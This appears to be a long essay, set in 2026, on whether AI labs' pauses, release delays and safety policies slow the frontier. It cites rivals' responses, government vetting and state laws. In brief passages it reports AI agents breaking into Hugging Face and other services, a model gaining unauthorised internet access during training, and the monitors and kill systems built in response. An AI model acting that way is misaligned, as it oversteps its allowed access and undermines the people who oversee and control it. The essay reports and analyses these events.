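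The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether AI can accelerate its own development without more chips. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software drives most of the progress towards human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute, explicitly assumes that no software-driven explosion occurs. If that assumption holds, waiting periods would matter little, and whoever controls the chip supply would largely control the pace. Otherwise, a lab's decisions about how to use its own models matter much more for its speed, though its rivals can make the opposite decisions.

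The simulations also leave out politics and imitation. Amodei argues that competitors copy a lab's responsible practices when these attract staff and customers, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He thinks this works best for the leading company, but also to some extent for others. If OpenAI and Google copied the 14-day wait, the two to four weeks would apply to the whole American frontier. Anthropic's example could also make it easier for Congress to pass the longer version. But a rival might take advantage of the wait to speed up, or a government worried about China might discourage any lab from waiting. The published figures measure only the direct effect of a commitment, and for a promise as short as 14 days, the indirect effects could easily be larger.

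### Disagreements about how much time matters

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be half its lead. Amodei is comparing the delay with the gaps between competitors, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, so both can be right. The next Claude may reach customers six weeks late while the research behind its successors loses only a few days. In that case, Anthropic would have given up significant sales for very little delay in the capabilities it worries about.

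Amodei himself set a more demanding standard in the first of his two essays on the subject, where he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. On the model's figures they are right, because even the national 60-day rule gains only about four months. Lifland goes further and argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China.

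Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, not a lead of some months. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, an advantage that he says amounts to several years and would last through a slowdown. If China put half of its compute into research and a US lab matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for other work (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). American labs could therefore slow down, devote more of their compute to safety and security, and still do research as fast as Chinese labs. Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might take no longer overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

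This is a good argument for national measures as long as export controls hold and China doesn't pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart. Parrack discusses both risks as objections. The argument is much weaker for a lab acting alone. Anthropic has no 3.5-fold advantage over OpenAI, which probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. An American lab that moved most of its chips from research to safety could stay level with a Chinese competitor but would lose ground to an American one.

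A commenter on an AI forum gives the most optimistic estimate of what stopping could achieve, finding it plausible that a halt by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone would add five to ten years. The commenter argues that everyone else mostly follows these three. For example, many researchers had been experimenting with ways to train models to reason at length, but other companies put vast resources into the method only after OpenAI showed that it worked.

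Five to ten years seems far from the AI Futures Project's one year, but the two figures measure different things. The one year is how long China would need to reach today's American level, while the commenter is estimating how much later a future milestone would arrive. If the frontier would have reached that milestone in T years, a follower that is g years behind and works at a fraction s of the frontier's speed needs

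(T + g) / s years.

On the AI Futures Project's figures, China is either four months behind the frontier and would work at a third of its speed, or eight months behind and would work at two thirds of its speed. For a milestone three years away, China would take 10 years in the first case and 5.5 in the second, a delay of 7 or 2.5 years. For a milestone one year away, the delay would be 3 or 1.5 years. The commenter's range is therefore possible, but only if the milestone is distant and followers learn very little by themselves. Meta, SpaceXAI and other companies would also have to do no better than the Chinese labs, even though they could hire researchers and rent chips from the three companies that had stopped.

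By the same reasoning, a single lab has much less influence. If only one of the three stops, the followers can still copy the other two. The commenter nevertheless thinks any one of them stopping would be significant, as a step towards all three stopping.

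## When one AI lab moved first or held back

Several times since 2019, an AI lab has held back a model, launched something new or slowed down. Its rivals' next moves provide a rough check on the theories and simulations. There have been fewer than ten major episodes, none with a control group, so the best guide to what would have happened otherwise is what rivals were doing before the lab acted. Much of the detail also comes from the labs, which have an interest in seeming both careful and ahead of their rivals.

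### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, which they trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing and released in August 2019. OpenAI therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, and withholding its own for another two and a half months achieved little.

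Other groups were split on whether to follow OpenAI's example. Researchers in Seattle built Grover, a similar model, to study fake news, and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019 without a staged release. By then Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. So someone would probably have published a model like GPT-2 within about a year even if OpenAI had never announced it, although the Brown students were following OpenAI's published description and would have taken longer without it.

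In March 2025, OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as a product of its older view that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, had worked on the release and accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought GPT-2 had been an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's account did not mention staged deployment, which means releasing a model in steps and evaluating it along the way. If a company's account of its motives can change this much in six years, its explanations for more recent decisions also deserve some caution.

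### ChatGPT and the chatbots before it

At least two companies could have released a capable chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google showed its LaMDA model in May 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged the company's reputation. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it.

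Both companies then stopped holding back. Anthropic began offering Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its Bard chatbot a week later, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the race caught Google unprepared despite what should have been a head start of years. Both companies already had the models and needed those months to turn them into products, so the delay doesn't show how long it takes to catch up with a new technology.

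Anthropic's decision not to launch Claude in mid-2022 probably delayed the AI boom by about half a year at most. That estimate assumes Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT, but a little-known company might not have attracted as many users. Google might have started the boom even earlier by releasing LaMDA in 2021, though it was probably less useful than ChatGPT. In either case, the delay could last only until one lab with a good enough chatbot released it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

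OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT also brought forward the arrival of a popular chatbot, which was already on its way. Meta had put a chatbot online in August 2022, and Character.AI, founded by two of LaMDA's developers after they left Google, opened its own to the public in September. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific text, but withdrew it after three days because it made things up. None of these products set off a boom, so ChatGPT's quality and timing clearly mattered. But with so many companies trying, another popular chatbot would probably have appeared within months. The surge in chip sales that followed may have come several months earlier because of OpenAI, but probably not years earlier.

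### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly to make copying harder. The table shows when other developers released their own reasoning models.

| Developer | Model | Released | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
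| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips than OpenAI, took a little over four months to roughly match o1 on mathematics tests with R1. It released a preview only ten weeks after o1, which is very little time for a project that starts from nothing. DeepSeek had already described the learning algorithm it would use for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Researchers at Google DeepMind had also published work on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI's launch probably brought other labs' models forward by some months by attracting investment to the method.

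OpenAI had even less influence over who could use the method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, and after that any competent team could build on its work. OpenAI had kept its reasoning traces secret, but this protected it for only 19 weeks.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, but let only selected partners use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

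OpenAI responded a week later with its own restricted model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.4 for selected security professionals. OpenAI was less selective than Anthropic. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

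On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at hacking. On the same day, Willison (2026) noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

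OpenAI did hold back one version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had fewer guardrails than the public model. In May it gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who considered it roughly equal to Mythos. Anthropic later adopted much the same arrangement. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it replaced its Mythos preview with two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are identical except that Fable 5, the version for general use, does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry.

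OpenAI would probably have restricted its most permissive cyber models even without Anthropic's example, though that example may have persuaded it to expand its trusted-access programme sooner. Willison (2026) found that OpenAI had launched the programme in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and the company was already planning as though each new model might prove dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise calls Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

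Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start of about three weeks before a comparable model became publicly available. The head start is longer if only models without guardrails count, because at the usual lag an open-weight equivalent would arrive in October or November 2026. Its value depends on how many flaws Anthropic's partners could fix before attackers found them. The announcement also alarmed governments, which may have mattered more than the delay.

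### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's first slowdown of 2026 followed an accident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI suspended some of its research afterward. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking ability. Its safety policy then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

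On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models the company intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring would still need that computing power after the pause, so it may have slowed OpenAI for longer than two weeks.

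The product was not held up for long. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra did have critical hacking ability and would need stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the model was already on the market ten days later. That was less than five weeks after the first warning. Outsiders can't tell how much sooner OpenAI would have launched it otherwise.

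Anthropic also paused some training, but possibly not in response to OpenAI. On 14 August, it said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) remarked that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that, about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The companies may not have begun their pauses in the order they disclosed them. Anthropic said it had paused because of two incidents with its own models that came to light in late July, so both companies may have reacted to similar accidents at about the same time.

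OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without a live connection and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. No other lab is known to have paused in response.

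Siegler lists less flattering explanations for the summer's restraint. Labs might have wanted to shut out new competitors, limit their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of chips. The shortage was real, and in September heavy use of Astra forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A lab that lacks the chips for its next training run gives up little by postponing it, so the pauses are weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than if OpenAI had had chips to spare.

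### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and 14-day waiting period on 30 November 2026, along with a pause in general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If so, the delay was more deliberate than the summer's pauses, when both labs were dealing with accidents.

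No rival had announced a matching delay by 5 December, but rivals had had only five days to respond because Anthropic kept its delay to itself until the end of November. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared industry-wide safety standards. That was too soon to be a response, and proposing a standard is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

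Two uncertainties make the delay hard to judge. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if it thought this necessary, so six weeks may not be the final length. It is also unclear when pretraining would have begun without the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to post-training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might also be able to check.

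Anthropic may have lost less ground from the delay than it seems, because OpenAI had lost time too. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, and its largest run stayed on hold for longer than the August pause. If both labs lost about a month in the autumn, Anthropic's six weeks did little to change which of them was ahead. This also means the two companies together slowed the American frontier a little in 2026 without any agreement.

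### Does good practice spread?

Amodei uses hiring to explain how his "Race to the Top" works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk can help the public hold every lab accountable.

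He does not name any practice that spread through hiring or any company that changed its mind, so outsiders can't check the claim. There is some evidence that staff care about safety when they choose an employer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had also recently left when it announced its pause in August 2026. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. This suggests that employees can put pressure on a lab, but they may do so because of what they see at work, whether or not a rival sets a better example.

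Public statements spread quickly. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was raising the idea of slowing development within days. Both companies endorsed their employees' petition within hours of its publication in July. In September, Altman said that a shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He said this within days of Amodei's first essay on pacing, but the essay apparently wasn't what persuaded him. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) cites a report from 11 September, the day before the essay made headlines, that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs.

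Safety measures that leave products on sale also seem to spread fairly easily. By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had built similar systems that monitor a model in training or testing, alert people and stop the model if necessary. Both had also asked METR to review their incidents. Longer delays seem to spread less easily. Nolan writes that the two companies were competing to seem the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. As long as customers would leave for that reason, rivals have a reason to copy a safety measure only until it loses them sales. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", since companies had so far slowed down only when they chose to.

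Amodei acknowledges that this strategy has a drawback, because a leading lab also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate, so everyone is worse off when rivals match both its standards and its speed. And since Amodei says that a lab can influence others from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to push the frontier forward. He likes the hiring mechanism but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

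Whether Mowshowitz is right about the bargain depends on how much a leading lab speeds up its rivals. The example of reasoning models suggests that a new product can lead labs across the industry to adopt a method months sooner. A race to the top would not make up for that if it added only a few weeks of testing at each lab, but it could easily be worth the lost time if it led rivals to adopt safeguards that prevented a catastrophe.

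### The spread of safety policies

Policies on dangerous capabilities are the best test of Amodei's claim, because companies publish them and anyone can compare them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after developing the idea with the group that later became METR. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle.

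| Developer | Policy | Published | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | 17 |

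By 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. The policies shared a structure in which the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, decides how to test for them, and sets out which safeguards it will add if a model has them. Twelve companies are unlikely to have settled on this design independently, so Anthropic and METR had a real influence on it.

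Their influence on whether companies had a policy at all is less certain. Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four of the six policies in the table appeared that month. For those companies, a government deadline explains the timing much better than competition for staff and customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies before the Seoul promise, and OpenAI's three-month gap is consistent with imitation. But OpenAI had already announced in late October 2023, a few days before the British summit, that it was working on a policy.

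Critics say that rivals copied the form of Anthropic's policy more than its substance. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The final version of xAI's policy, from August 2025, allowed the company to release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. The French non-profit SaferAI rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave them all low scores: Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic had started the practice, but it scored only two percentage points higher than OpenAI, which followed it.

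The labs also followed one another in weakening their promises. In October 2024, Anthropic added to its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without comparable protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI gave itself a similar option that April, and also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its policy. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

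Each of these changes makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to press ahead. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, stricter safeguards at one lab do much less to protect the world. Amodei hopes competition will raise standards, but it can also lower them, because when every lab's promise depends on what the others do, one careless developer can release them all from their obligations.

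Still, at least one of the copied policies affected what a company did. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down work on Astra, as its Preparedness Framework required. Anthropic, which had introduced the idea of such thresholds three years earlier, said days later that it didn't need to pause. We can't know whether OpenAI would have slowed down without the framework, since the break-in at Hugging Face gave it other reasons. The next version may also be less strict, since OpenAI was already rewriting the policy when it announced its pause.

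## When governments and a lab pulled in different directions

In 2026, the US government twice restricted who could use Anthropic's models, first after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use, and later because officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union were turning labs' voluntary safety practices into formal rules.

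### Limits on military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. By early 2026 it was the only company that had supplied AI for the department's classified systems, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

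In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it didn't accept the department's terms, he would cut it off or compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label bars the military from using Claude and contractors from using it in their work for the department.

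Other labs quickly replaced Anthropic. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own deal within about a day of the ban. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but listed some limits and left OpenAI in charge of its own safeguards. The limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control, whereas Anthropic had wanted a restriction beyond existing law. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans. Google reached an agreement in April that gave it no veto over lawful operations.

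The department therefore got the AI it wanted, and Anthropic's refusal mainly changed who supplied it. The refusal may also have won Americans some protection from surveillance, since OpenAI would have had less reason to tighten its contract if Anthropic hadn't drawn wide attention to the issue.

The courts have so far split. The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two places. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In the majority's view, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests, and the department had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc,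 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would redesign Claude to block tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The court accepted a developer's control over its model's behaviour, which is its main tool for safety, as grounds for excluding the developer. That reasoning could affect any lab that sells to the military.

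Losing the contract cost Anthropic little. At $200 million, it was worth about what the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. The label could have done more damage by scaring off contractors, but it didn't stop Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI in revenue that year. Anthropic kept its limits, and its models gave it some leverage. Within two months of the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

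### From Mythos to government vetting

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Fifteen months later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and within weeks the White House was planning to vet new models.

Several pieces of evidence connect Mythos to the order Trump signed on 2 June. In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House committee staff on their new models (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). The same week, the White House's cyber office held two meetings about the risks of advanced AI, including Mythos. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said officials were considering an order requiring models that could create vulnerabilities to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security,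 Hassett Says*, 2026). *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), a news report from August, states that concerns over Mythos triggered the order.

But some of the policy was already under way. One source told Axios that a plan for the Pentagon to test models before government agencies used them predated Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) adds that many of the ideas had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos at hacking, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, so officials would soon have faced the same problem even without Mythos.

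Anthropic may therefore have brought the order forward by only a few weeks. The effect was probably larger, because Anthropic also refused to release the model it had built and explained why, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Without Anthropic's warning, officials might not have acted until someone used such a model in a serious attack.

Anthropic had much less influence over what the government did next. The June order set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government early access to their most powerful models. Agencies were to develop classified tests to decide which models the system would cover. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allowed 30, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

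Ten days later, the Commerce Department bypassed the government's voluntary system and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The ban shut out some of the people who had invented Mythos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone and did not begin restoring access for more than two weeks. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites unofficial sources who say that the administration had first asked Anthropic to disable the model temporarily, and that Anthropic refused. If they are right, the government made its voluntary system compulsory when a lab refused to comply.

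OpenAI gave way sooner. It had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to making such a process the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the system as de facto licensing.

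The government's interventions delayed these releases by weeks, about as long as the labs' own pauses. They restricted who could use a finished model but didn't stop either company from working on the next one. The current extent of the vetting is hard to know. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

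### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence" with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The promises are voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

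The accord's only connection with Mythos is that it came nearly six months later. In that time, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, employees had petitioned for a way to slow AI down, and Amodei and Altman had both spoken in favour of doing so. Any of these may have mattered more. The accord also did not include the limit on pace that Anthropic had been asking for. It is closer to what all six companies could accept, which suggests that the most reluctant company influenced the text at least as much as the most cautious one.

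The accord's one visible use came in December, when AI labs found weaknesses in common encryption and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton publicly reminded them that they had committed in the accord to act responsibly (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A voluntary promise can at least give officials something to hold a company to.

### How company policies became law

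A lab's influence on rules is easiest to trace in California. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Anthropic had published the first such framework two years earlier, and its rivals had followed. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that the leading labs already did much of what the bill required.

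New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are based on the same idea. The EU code is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

| Rule | Taken from company practice | What lawmakers or drafters added | Dropped along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Published safety frameworks and model reports | A duty to follow the framework, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million | Independent audits |
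| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Written safety protocols | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and fines of up to $30 million |
| EU code (July 2025) | Frameworks with risk levels, tests and matching safeguards | A fixed list of risks to assess, outside evaluation in many cases, reports to the EU's AI Office | Large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess |

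Companies and investors fought hardest against rules that would have let someone else judge their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI later asked him to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote most of the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53 after industry lobbying. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the Act's sponsor when he ran for Congress. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

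Regulators went further than imitation between labs had, reaching companies that might never have copied Anthropic willingly. SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so Meta can no longer leave loss of control out of its framework. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own policy three months before the code appeared.

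SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly leaves the contents to the developer. A developer may weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this.

Anthropic also didn't bring about these laws alone. Governments had asked companies to publish such policies at the summits in Britain and Seoul, and SB 53 drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. If no lab had written a policy first, legislators would probably still have passed something. They might instead have copied the licensing rules for medicines or aircraft, which could have been stricter. Anthropic gave them a design they knew companies could accept, which probably made the laws easier to pass and weaker.

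The state laws may not last. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft bill from early June 2026 would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. What happens to the rules that labs failed to stop in California or New York could then depend on the labs' influence in Washington.

### The request to pause cryptography research

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken commonly used encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power, according to VandeHei. Officials feared that China would steal the work.

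The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so it is in doubt whether the request was made at all.

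The companies replied in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

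If the reports are right, the government got secrecy and some say over what the labs disclosed, but no public promise to stop. Anthropic published four papers on a different kind of cryptography on 30 November, some weeks after the reported request. This suggests that the two sides were negotiating over particular pieces of work, rather than the government issuing orders. It doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored the request, because the papers may have been finished earlier or the government may have approved them.

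The NSA also knew about the weaknesses because the labs had told it. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the agency credited disclosures by leading AI companies in its public warning on 2 December. A government can't easily stop research it doesn't know about, though it can block a product once it is on sale. If labs learn that reporting a discovery leads to an order to stop, they have a reason to report less, unless the law requires them to report or inspectors work inside the company.

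### Capture and override

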